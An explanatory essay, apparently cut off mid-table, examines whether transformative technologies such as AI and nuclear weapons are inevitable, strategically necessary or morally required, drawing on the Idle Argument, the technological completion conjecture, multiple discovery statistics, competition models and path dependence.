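# Whether transformative technology must be developed, and how to reason about the question

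## What it means to say a technology must be developed

"This technology has to be built" is a common claim in debates about nuclear weapons, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI), and it has three distinct meanings. It may be a claim of inevitability, meaning that the technology will arrive by some date whatever people do. It may be a claim of strategic necessity, meaning that a particular state or company has to develop the technology because rivals otherwise will. Or it may be a claim of moral necessity, meaning that people ought to develop the technology because forgoing it would be seriously wrong.

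Each claim can be true while the other two are false. If any trained chemist can make a dangerous new street drug from common ingredients, someone will, whatever laws governments pass. The drug's arrival is then inevitable, but no government needs its own supply as protection against it, and nobody has a moral duty to invent it.

If two hostile states could each build a new missile, and either would be defenceless if only the other had it, each has to build it. But a treaty that both could verify would keep the missile from being built, so it is not inevitable. Forgoing it would also wrong no one, since both populations would be safer without it. A vaccine against a disease of very poor people may be necessary only in the moral sense. The patients cannot pay, no rival is working on it and it may never exist, but leaving it undeveloped may still be seriously wrong.

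In political debate, people usually make these claims together. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies have to lead in it so that American values prevail over China's. Senators took up all three ideas, which correspond loosely to moral necessity, inevitability and strategic necessity.

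Leach objects that the witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that regulation could stall it. Separating the claims removes part of the contradiction, since AI could be unstoppable worldwide even if one country could easily lose its lead. But a witness who means this is making a strategic argument and has to show that falling behind would be dangerous, which the inevitability of AI does not establish.

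### What people can choose

A claim that a technology must be developed also has to specify what must happen. People may be arguing about whether a capability ever exists, when it first exists, in what order it and related technologies appear, what form it takes, or whether anyone deploys it. Nuclear technology shows that these are separate questions. Even if physicists were bound to learn how to split the atom eventually, it would not follow that bombs had to come before power stations, that reactors had to be of a type that yields material for bombs, or that every state able to build a bomb had to do so. Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026) argues against the belief that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task) is bound to come. It points out that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons; none has any today.

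The Senate witnesses mostly took it as settled that advanced AI would exist, and discussed how it should be released and used. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said developers could either give people and institutions time to get used to the technology or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach calls this a false dichotomy, since the system exists in both cases. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for rules on particular uses of AI and none on the technology itself, which confines the choice to deployment. By contrast, an open letter published in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. This request was about timing, so even a sound argument that no ban on AI could last for ever does not answer it.

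### Why "inevitable" needs a date

Borretti observes that "inevitable", used without a date, covers the entire future, in which almost anything will happen. Human extinction is inevitable in this sense, if only because of thermodynamics. Borretti therefore proposes the term "n-inevitable", meaning inevitable within n years. Someone might hold, for example, that superintelligence is 10-inevitable.

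Specifying a date guards against inferring that a technology should be built now because it will arrive eventually. Even if humans will not be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, it does not follow that anyone should build superintelligence today. Borretti compares this inference to reasoning that since death will come someday, it may as well come now. The same caution applies to the technological completion conjecture, which predicts that all important capabilities will arrive eventually if research continues but sets no deadline. A dated claim, however, can turn out wrong. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal extraction, predicted in 1909 that the pace of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

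Borretti denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable, because so few people could build it. According to Borretti, two companies in one city lead the field, spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly, and draw on the same small pool of specialists. Governments could regulate such a concentrated activity. The argument is strong for short periods but weaker for long ones, because if the cost of building such systems falls, more people will be able to build them, and a halt will have to bind them all. The argument also establishes only that governments could stop the work, not whether they will.

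Whether a technology is inevitable also depends on whose choices are considered. One company that gives up a project may change nothing if a competitor carries on, but governments acting together have options that no company has. A group of states might therefore be able to prevent a technology that no single firm could stop. A complete claim of inevitability specifies both a date and the actors whose choices it covers.

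Being inevitable is also different from being likely. Fisher and Severini describe two camps among people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans across a range of tasks) to transform society. The strong camp considers the transformation certain, while the weak camp, which includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers it probable if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible.

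An example with invented numbers shows how a high probability can coexist with a real choice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments agree to halt work on some technology. If they do, the chance that it exists within 20 years is 20%; if they do not, it is 95%. The overall probability is then

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.875.

A forecaster would be right to put the chance of arrival at 87.5%. The technology is still not 20-inevitable, because inevitability requires a probability close to 1 under every available course of action, and under the halt the technology probably does not arrive. A forecast averages the probability of arrival over those courses, weighted by how likely people are to take each one, so a forecaster may be confident mainly because they expect nobody to intervene.

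### The Idle Argument

Ancient philosophers already knew the mistake of treating what will happen as what would happen anyway. Cicero discusses it in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum, an online collection of philosophical texts, carries in Latin and English. The reasoning, known as the Idle Argument, runs as follows:

1. If it is your fate to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
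2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
4. Therefore there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero remarks that the same reasoning would remove all action from life. He adds that the argument can be made without the word "fate", by starting from the claim that it has been true from all eternity that you will recover. The *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) gives the premise in general form: if an event will occur, it will occur whether or not you act in a given way. The argument is easily extended from medicine to technology. If a technology is going to be built, parliament cannot prevent it by passing a law; if it is not, the law is unnecessary; so the law is pointless.

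Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He held that some facts are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. Other facts are complex, because they include the actions that bring them about. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he must still sleep with a woman, and if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must still have an opponent. Recovery from an illness may also be complex, with the doctor's visit as much fated as the cure. The term for such linked events in the English translation is "condestinate".

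The reply works because "it will happen" does not imply "it would happen even if people acted differently". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* makes a related distinction between fatalism, the view that events are destined to occur no matter what we do, and determinism, the view that they follow from causes and natural laws. Human decisions can be among those causes, so someone who thinks that every decision has a cause can still believe that laws and treaties make a difference.

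Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, was not satisfied with Chrysippus's reply. He argued that if earlier causes produce everything, then all events form one connected web, they happen by necessity, and nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus had explained why the doctor matters, but not whether the patient was free not to call one. A similar doubt applies to technology, because a treaty might well stop a weapon, yet competitive pressure might make it nearly impossible for any government to sign one.

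Anyone who argues this way is no longer claiming that the technology will arrive whatever we do, but that it will arrive because of what we will do. The new claim may be correct, but it requires evidence about people, such as their incentives, beliefs and ability to cooperate. In the Senate hearings Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the state of the industry to a gold rush. He was forecasting human behaviour that he, as a legislator, had some power to change. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a similar shift in essays by Altman and by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, which on its reading present the arrival of AGI as historically inevitable. Altman wrote that the path to the new age "is paved with compute, energy, and human will", which means that its arrival depends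 on people wanting it.

Believing that a technology is inevitable can help make it so. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be in large part because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was, since that belief gives each of them a reason to try to be first. They offer this as a judgement and do not measure the effect. If they are right, the eventual arrival of AGI would not prove that the people who called it inevitable were correct at the time.

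### Transformative technology, risk and deep uncertainty

These questions are not urgent for most inventions. The dispute is about transformative technology, a term that comes largely from discussions of AI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. The analyst Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition at least uses a historical benchmark, since it requires a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The agricultural revolution turned hunter-gatherers into members of large settled societies. The industrial revolution brought mechanised manufacturing and began a period of self-sustaining economic growth that continues today.

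Electricity and the internal combustion engine changed daily life and spread through the whole economy, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think neither by itself changed civilization as deeply as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They treat nuclear weapons as transformative in a narrower sense, because these transformed warfare and international relations without having wide economic uses. It would be odd to give nuclear weapons so narrow a place when asking what people must develop, since the question matters as much for a weapon that could destroy civilization as for a machine that could enrich it. A transformative technology is therefore best understood as one that would change the conditions of human life on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or that could end civilization.

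According to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, all levels of transformation involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. Trying to eliminate electricity now, for instance, would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. A society that regrets developing a transformative technology may therefore be unable to reverse the change.

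Such a society is also likely to decide without reliable odds. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, as a fire insurer does with houses. He used "uncertainty" for situations that are largely unique and so can't be grouped this way. Knight conceded that the distinction often makes no difference to a person facing a single decision, who will turn an opinion into rough odds and act on them. He also thought that sensible people rarely treat a decision as wholly isolated, since gains and losses tend to even out over a lifetime, but he made an exception for a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. Decisions about technologies that could end civilization resemble that exception, because no later decisions could make up for a bad result.

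Deep uncertainty can involve more than unknown probabilities. RAND, a research organisation, defines it in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* as a situation where experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes. A plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could involve all three problems. Scientists might disagree about how rainfall would respond and how likely a severe drought would be, and governments might disagree about whether a cooler climate in one region justifies a drought in another. More research could narrow the scientific disagreements without bringing the governments any closer to agreement. In everyday speech, and in much writing on dangerous technologies, "risk" still means any chance of harm, whether or not anyone can measure it.

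### Five views and three questions

There are five competing views on what to do about transformative technologies. The first is that they will come whatever people decide, though historians who stress accident and choice dispute this. The second is that each developer has to build because others will. The third is that development is a duty because the technology could prevent deaths and losses. Opponents hold a fourth view, that people should refuse some technologies altogether. The fifth is that the order and speed of technologies' arrival matter more than a plain yes or no.

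The disagreement depends on three questions. What does history show about restraint, meaning decisions to delay, limit or give up a technology that people could have pursued? Which rule should guide a choice when nobody knows the probabilities? And who may make a decision that affects everyone?

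## The view that technology advances whatever people decide

People who think that technology advances whatever anyone decides usually begin by pointing out that inventions depend on one another. Nobody could make a telescope before someone learned to grind lenses, but once good lenses were common, many people could have. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2009) concludes, "If inventor X does not produce it, inventor Y will."

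Defenders of the view extend this reasoning from inventors to governments. They argue that if one country bans a technology, another will develop it. If every country holds back for a while, research in neighbouring fields continues, the technology becomes easier to build, and somebody eventually builds it. This extension is harder to defend than the original point, because another inventor may replace one who stops, but if all governments stop together, no other country is left to continue the work.

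### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009) gives the most careful version of the view in *The Future of Humanity*. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic ..." will eventually be attained. A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as crossing an ocean by air, so it does not predict that any particular machine will exist.

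Bostrom describes two ways a capability could arrive even if nobody prioritises it. People may reach it through some other technology, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, if every government stopped funding work on artificial viruses, medical research might still produce cheaper DNA synthesis and better automated laboratories, until a small group could do what once required a national programme.

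The condition that development efforts do not effectively cease refers to science and technology as a whole. Human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization would violate it, but a ban on a single field would not. The conjecture is therefore a serious challenge to anyone who wants to give up one dangerous technology permanently while keeping the rest of science, because the ban would have to hold even as progress elsewhere made it easier to break.

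But the conjecture can't prove that such a ban would fail. Bostrom lists two ways it could be false. Some possible capability might be too difficult to reach even with endless effort. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research continued, as would happen under a permanent, successful ban. Someone who cites the conjecture against a ban is assuming that no such case will occur, which is the point in dispute.

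Bostrom is also more cautious than many who cite the idea. He thinks someone could accept it without believing that the Industrial Revolution had to happen, and he leaves open the order in which technologies arrive and whether anyone uses them.

One objection is that the universe has finite time and resources, while the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, accepts this but calls it uninteresting. He cares whether an advanced civilization has all significant capabilities or could acquire a missing one if it needed or wanted to. This makes the conjecture easier to defend but also weaker, because a civilization that could build a terrible weapon at any time, but never did, would satisfy it. Sandberg worries that one small group wanting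 to build the weapon might be enough, even if the rest of the civilization did not.

Sandberg's examples show how long "eventually" can be. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, when electronic computers had already made it obsolete. Sandberg adds that workshops in Babbage's time could probably have made the parts accurately enough. If so, the delay of about 170 years had no technical cause. Sandberg describes the conjecture as in a sense a denial of path dependence (the lasting influence of early, often accidental events on which technology prevails), but only over the whole span of history. He also considers the danger of world-ending technologies a good reason to try to stop the conjecture from coming true, which would be pointless if its truth were already settled.

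### Older forms of technological determinism

The conjecture belongs to an older family of views known as technological determinism, which holds that technology follows its own course and that it shapes society more than society shapes it. These two claims are separate, since technology could develop along a fixed path and have little effect on politics, or people could choose its path freely and it could still transform politics.

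The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in the 1950s that technology had become autonomous. He used "technique" to mean all efficient methods, including administration and propaganda as well as machines. Ellul thought that once people can measure that one method is more efficient than the others, they adopt it almost automatically, so what looks like a choice is only the result of the comparison. The argument is most convincing where everyone agrees on what to measure. But voters may reject a power station that is the cheapest way to produce electricity if they also consider the risk of accidents.

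In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) began with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. He asked whether technologies appear in a fixed sequence and whether a given technology imposes a particular social order.

Heilbroner believed that technology develops in a fixed sequence. In his view, a society can't reach the age of the steam-mill before that of the hand-mill, or develop nuclear power before it has mastered electricity. As evidence, he noted that several people often make the same discovery at once, that technology rarely leaps far ahead of what came before, and that scientists can predict its general direction decades in advance. He explained the sequence by the limits of what people know and what their industries can make. Hero of Alexandria built a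 small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one required large, accurately shaped iron cylinders, and even in the eighteenth century James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit. Heilbroner admitted that his evidence was not proof, and that the order of any series of events can easily seem inevitable in hindsight.

Heilbroner was more hesitant about technology's effect on the social order. Steam power required factories, fixed hours and managers, but the Soviet Union had much the same machines as the capitalist countries under a different political system. He recommended a "soft determinism", in which machines both shape social relations and reflect them.

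Heilbroner's fixed sequence also applies only to societies that want to develop production technology, and many have not. Even a society that has an invention may not use it. French and then English makers introduced interchangeable parts, but the system did not become established in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions. He concluded that technology seems to move by itself mainly in a particular period, when markets and science have freed technical change but the institutions for guiding it are still rudimentary. On this account, technological change could stop seeming inevitable if public control were stronger.

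### Kelly's three kinds of evidence

Proving that technology had to develop as it did would require rerunning history and getting the same result. Kelly concedes that nobody can do this, and offers three kinds of indirect evidence: measurable trends that continue despite attempts to shift them, similar sequences of technology on separate continents, and inventions that several people made independently.

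His example of a steady trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. This trend held while chipmakers were investing heavily to keep it going. It shows that no single company's success or failure made much difference, but it is weak evidence of what would have happened if governments had tried to stop the industry.

Comparing continents comes closer to rerunning history. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares the Spanish with the Aztecs, whose civilization had developed separately for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés encountered it in 1519. Both had irrigated agriculture, cities on rectangular grids, currency, dyed cotton clothing, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve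 a problem. They compare this to the way vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina.

Some of the similarities are weaker evidence than they look. The list includes the concept of zero, which Spain did not invent. The idea came from India and reached Europe through Arab scholars. Barnett and colleagues also say that separate civilizations invented the wheel independently. The sociologist William Ogburn, writing in 1922, thought that people had very probably invented it only once, and he believed that societies borrowed from one another far more often than they invented the same thing. The differences also matter, since in 1519 the Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships and the Aztecs had none of them. Similar problems may well push societies towards similar solutions, but the dates can differ by thousands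 of years.

Kelly spends more time on independent invention than on any other evidence. Historians have listed 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. In *Convergence*, a chapter of his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*, Kelly compares the general idea of an electric bulb to an archetype in biology and each design to a species. He thinks the general idea is inevitable, but the shape, materials and circuit depend on money, culture, personality and luck.

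Kelly's best case comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept teams of nuclear physicists apart. The physicist and historian Spencer Weart found that six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, each worked out the four-factor formula, which is used to calculate whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. Kelly reasonably infers that if one team had missed it, another would have found it. But the teams wrote the formula differently and gave it different importance. Four treated it as mere theory, two used it in experiments, and one of those two went on to build a bomb. Kelly himself remarks that such particulars often matter more to us than what was inevitable.

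### Multiple discoveries and what they prove

In 1922, Ogburn and his fellow sociologist Dorothy Thomas began the systematic study of such cases by publishing a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list includes calculus, sunspots, oxygen, natural selection, the telegraph and the sewing machine.

The list supports claims about technology less than its length suggests. Most entries are results in science and mathematics, which one person could often reach with modest equipment. Only the last 13 are grouped as practical mechanical inventions, although the electrical entries include several more devices. Independent discoveries were also sometimes years apart. Gregor Mendel presented his findings on heredity in 1865, and the three other discoverers on the list reached them in 1900. A 35-year delay hardly affects the claim that a discovery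 will come eventually, but it may matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to postpone developing a weapon.

*Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that the sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. Henry Cavendish, for instance, left many discoveries unpublished, and later scientists made them again without knowing of his work. Other multiples are never recognized because researchers give up a problem when they hear that someone else has solved it.

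Surveys support the idea that near misses are common. Kelly cites a survey of 1,718 American scientists, in which 46% believed that someone had anticipated their work once or twice and 16% three times or more. He also cites a study of patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions. In 70% of cases, both sides could prove that they had working models within a year of each other. These disputes are not a representative sample of inventions, because they arise only when two inventors claim the same one.

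Merton's version is hard to test. Once a discovery is well known, nobody has a reason to make it again, so a discovery made by only one person never counts against his view. A list of discoveries that several people made independently also leaves out everything people could have discovered but didn't.

A further problem with inferring inevitability from multiples is that the discoverers, even if they had never met, were usually responding to the same influences. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also explains multiples by shared conditions. He suggests that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and social needs or developments within the science have drawn enough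 investigators to the problem.

This explanation makes individual scientists replaceable, but people can still change the influences on them. Governments and universities decide which research to fund, which results to keep secret and which careers to reward. If they all changed these decisions at once, they would affect rivals such as Bell and Gray alike. Multiple discovery is therefore good evidence that one person's refusal achieves little, but much weaker evidence that a refusal by everyone who pays for the work would achieve little.

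The statistics of multiples lead to a similar result. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price in 1963 and the psychologist Dean Simonton in 1979 compared the number of discoveries with two discoverers, three discoverers and so on to a Poisson distribution. This is the pattern that appears when events happen independently and at random, like raindrops falling on paving stones. If each discovery has m discoverers on average in some period, the share with exactly k discoverers is

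P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Suppose that 1,000 discoveries are within reach and that the average is one discoverer each. The formula gives the following numbers.

| Independent discoverers | Discoveries out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three | 61 |
| Four or more | 19 |

Of the 632 discoveries that people make, 264 (about 42%) are multiples, enough for a historian to fill a long catalogue. Yet in the same period people miss 368 of the 1,000 possible discoveries, or 37% (e^−1), even though all of them are within reach. For fewer than 5% to be missed, each possible discovery would need about three discoverers on average.

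*Convergence* reports that Simonton found the Poisson pattern in 1,546 cases, and Kelly takes it as a sign that inventors are interchangeable. He may be right about that, but if discoveries happen at random, some will also be missed.

The gaps shrink with time. If the missed discoveries stay within reach and research continues at the same rate, only about 5% of the original 1,000 remain unmade after three periods, and fewer than 1% after five. This fits Bostrom's conjecture well, but the calculation assumes that every discovery attracts the same effort. If a ban reduced the average for one technology from 1 to 0.1 per period, the chance of a period passing without it would rise from 37% to 90%. If a period is ten years, the technology would have a 37% chance of still not existing after a century. The formula doesn't show whether governments could achieve such a reduction. That depends on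 how many people want the technology, how much it costs and how easily they can hide the work.

### How competition could remove the choice

Even if governments could in principle stop a technology, competition might prevent them from doing so for long. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism of this kind in 2015 and named it military-economic adaptationism. It resembles natural selection and works as follows:

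1. Societies choose their tools and institutions freely, for all sorts of reasons, including religion, habit and politics.
2. Some of these choices make a society richer or stronger in war than others do.
3. Societies compete for territory, trade and influence.
4. Those that chose less powerful tools lose ground. Their rivals conquer them, outgrow them or frighten them into copying.
5. After enough rounds, the societies that remain mostly use the powerful tools.

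Unlike Ellul's account, this account does not require people to prefer efficiency. A farming people may value its way of life above wealth and refuse to build factories, but if its neighbours build them and make guns, the refusal may not last. An observer who saw only the result might conclude that industry had been inevitable, although each society had a real choice.

Free choices can add up to a nearly certain result. Suppose each of ten rival states has a 10% chance per generation of adopting a new weapon. The chance that at least one adopts it is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, within one generation and 96% within three. Once one state adopts it, the others are under pressure to follow. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the states decide independently. If all ten joined an enforceable treaty, their decisions would no longer be independent and the calculation would not apply.

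Dafoe regards scale as the most important condition. Competition may leave only a few workable paths over centuries and across many societies, but the preferences of engineers, customers and officials can decide the outcome over a few years in a single industry. Historians who find choice everywhere in the design of one machine may therefore be right, and so may those who see a clear direction over thousands of years.

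The mechanism also works only if competition is strong and the technology gives a large enough advantage. An isolated society, or one with secure borders and friendly neighbours, can keep a less powerful tool for a long time. If a technology gives no military or economic advantage, competition does not favour it. Because competition acts on tools that already exist, it explains their spread better than their invention.

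Competition favors tools that provide power, even if everyone would be happier without them. When a technology could end civilization, competition may not even favor survival. Natural selection removes harmful traits because organisms without them live on, but a global catastrophe might leave no other society to carry on without the technology that caused it.

### The Mechanize essay

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, combine most of these arguments in *The future of AI is already written* and state the view in an unusually strong form. "Whether we like it or not, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies", Barnett and colleagues write, and in roughly the same order and way. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. Bostrom leaves the order of technologies open and Kelly leaves their form open, so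 evidence that would be enough to support either of their views may not be enough to support this one.

One of the essay's four claims is that people discover the "tech tree", a diagram of which inventions have to come before which others, rather than design it. Besides the Aztecs and the telephone, the essay cites the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly first ran within about a month of each other in 1937. It also estimates that enough computing power to train the language model GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

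These examples show that invention can follow quickly once its requirements are in place, but it does not always do so. Sandberg uses "sleeping beauties" to describe technologies that people knew about long before anyone made the necessary investment, such as long-distance semaphore systems. A technology's requirements determine the earliest date it can appear, but not the latest.

The essay's second claim is that humanity does not control its technological trajectory. The essay acknowledges that many countries restrict nuclear power and that nobody has developed human cloning, but it gives these cases little weight. It argues that nuclear power has substitutes, such as coal and gas, that work about as well at a similar price. Cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. According to the essay, the proper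 test is a technology with quick, overwhelming advantages and no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to limit them. It adds that Catholic monarchies failed to contain the printing press, that smugglers took the designs of British industrial machines abroad, and that the American government gave up its restrictions on strong encryption within five years.

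The distinction between technologies with and without substitutes is useful and fits Dafoe's mechanism. But the presses, machines and encryption programs already existed when governments tried to control them, so their history shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading, which is a different problem from preventing its invention. The argument also risks being circular, because if people give up a technology, a defender of the essay can reply that its advantages were too small or that not enough time has passed. To make the claim testable, someone would have to say beforehand which technologies qualify and how long people would have to do without one to disprove it. Kulveit also objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together.

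The third claim is that the full automation of work is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues compare two ways to clean rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think the same reasoning applies to nearly every job, and that a country which refused to adopt AI would quickly fall far behind. The example explains why businesses would want full automation if it worked and was cheap enough. But the authors conclude that the creation of machines that replace workers is inevitable because such machines will "likely" be far more competitive in the long run. A likely advantage makes their creation probable but not inevitable, and the authors give no date for it.

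Finally, they claim that full automation is desirable because it would bring material abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. This is a moral claim and needs its own defence. It also makes timing important. They want to speed up automation, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the company and help. If a company can speed up automation, others may be able to delay it, so even on the essay's account people still have a choice about when it happens.

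## The view that technology could have gone otherwise

Many historians and sociologists think that technology is contingent, meaning that it could have turned out differently if earlier events or choices had been different. Hardly anyone denies a mild version of this claim, such as that the telephone could have had another shape or arrived ten years later. The stronger claim that an industrial society might never have had telephones is much more controversial, and the plentiful evidence for the mild version does not establish it.

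### The bicycle and its users

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, published by Pinch and Bijker in 1984, became the founding text of the approach called the social construction of technology. Its best-known example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the leading design was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. As IMechE's *Revolutions that freed the masses* explains, it had no gears, so the size of the front wheel determined its speed. Makers therefore built very large front wheels, which made the bicycle fast but easy to tip over.

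To explain how the bicycle's design changed, sociologists first identify the groups for whom the machine had a particular meaning. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists bicycle producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling altogether. Young men could enjoy the high-wheeler because riding it was daring, but women and older men considered it dangerous. Because the groups had different problems, inventors offered different solutions, including tricycles and bicycles with smaller wheels. Eventually the groups stopped arguing and one design became standard, a step that sociologists call closure.

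Closure can happen without everyone agreeing on what the problem was. According to *The Social Construction*, a summary of the case, John Dunlop saw the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Many people found it ugly and impractical, and racing cyclists did not mind vibration. But air tyres also turned out to make bicycles faster, which won the racers over. After 1898 cyclists took for granted that a bicycle had air tyres and a diamond-shaped frame.

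Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, conclude that technical facts always leave several designs possible, so a different design could always have won. The bicycle doesn't fully support this. Once a chain and gearing let a bicycle with small wheels go as fast as one with a large wheel, the low "safety" bicycle offered speed to racers and safety to everyone else. Groups that disagreed about what a bicycle was for might have settled on this design in most reruns of history, and its basic layout has lasted more than a century.

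The bicycle case is better evidence that a design's merits depend on who is judging, and that some groups have more say than others. If women had been the main customers in the 1870s, makers might have looked for a safer bicycle sooner. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, doubted that Pinch and Bijker's approach deals adequately with conflict between groups.

### How small events can decide the winner

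A technology can also win because it was slightly ahead early on. The economists Paul David and Brian Arthur made this form of path dependence prominent in the 1980s. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models customers who choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Railways are one example. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that a track gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it.

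Suppose that customers arrive one at a time, and that each is equally likely to prefer technology A or technology B. They value their favourite at 10 and the other at 6, and every earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. At first everyone buys their favourite. But once A leads by five adopters, it is worth one point more than B even to people who would otherwise prefer B, so everyone buys A from then on. Until one technology is five ahead, each customer is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one, so chance decides which of the two equally good technologies wins. This takes 25 customers on average.

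Arthur pointed out that the winner may even be the worse technology. Early customers care about what a product can do for them now, so they may pass over one that would have improved much more with wide use.

A model named after the mathematician George Pólya shows why early events matter so much. An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. The colours represent technologies that attract new users in proportion to the users they already have.

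The chance of drawing red twice at the start is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of drawing white twice is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After two draws, the urn is therefore equally likely to contain one, two or three red balls. The same pattern holds for any number of draws, n. A particular sequence with k red draws has the probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)! in whatever order the colours come, and there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives

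P(k red draws out of n) = 1/(n+1).

Over time the share of red balls settles, because one more ball hardly changes an urn that holds thousands. But *History Matters* emphasises that every final share was equally likely at the start, so 10% red was as likely as 50% or 90%.

The urn also shows why intervening early is easier. If the first three draws are red, red has a 94% chance of ending up in the majority, but if the urn already contains 500 balls of each colour, three red draws in a row raise that chance only from 50% to about 54%.

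Real markets may have stronger or weaker feedback than the urn. *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback* studies models in which a colour's chance of gaining the next ball is proportional to the number of balls it already has, raised to a power p. If p is 0, popularity makes no difference, and the shares approach half and half whatever happened early on. If p is 1, the model is Pólya's urn. If p is greater than 1, one colour eventually gets every new ball. All these models assume that the competitors are equally good, which critics of path dependence dispute.

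### The dispute over the keyboard

David's main example, published in 1985, was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout most offices had, offices bought the layout most typists knew, and retraining was expensive. David argued that this kept QWERTY in place even though the Dvorak layout, patented in 1936, was arguably faster.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor. They later added that path dependence is often harmless, because the path taken may be as good as any other. In other cases, people regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. Liebowitz and Margolis thought path dependence shows a market has failed only if a better option was known and achievable at the time.

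Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, went further and argued that QWERTY had been an excellent design. On early typewriters each key swung a metal arm up to the paper, and neighbouring arms tended to jam when used in quick succession. Kay found that QWERTY gave neighbouring arms to letters that rarely follow one another in English. He then counted how often typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would have used neighbouring arms in succession if the machine had had other layouts.

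| Layout | Risky letter pairs in the novel | Average gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
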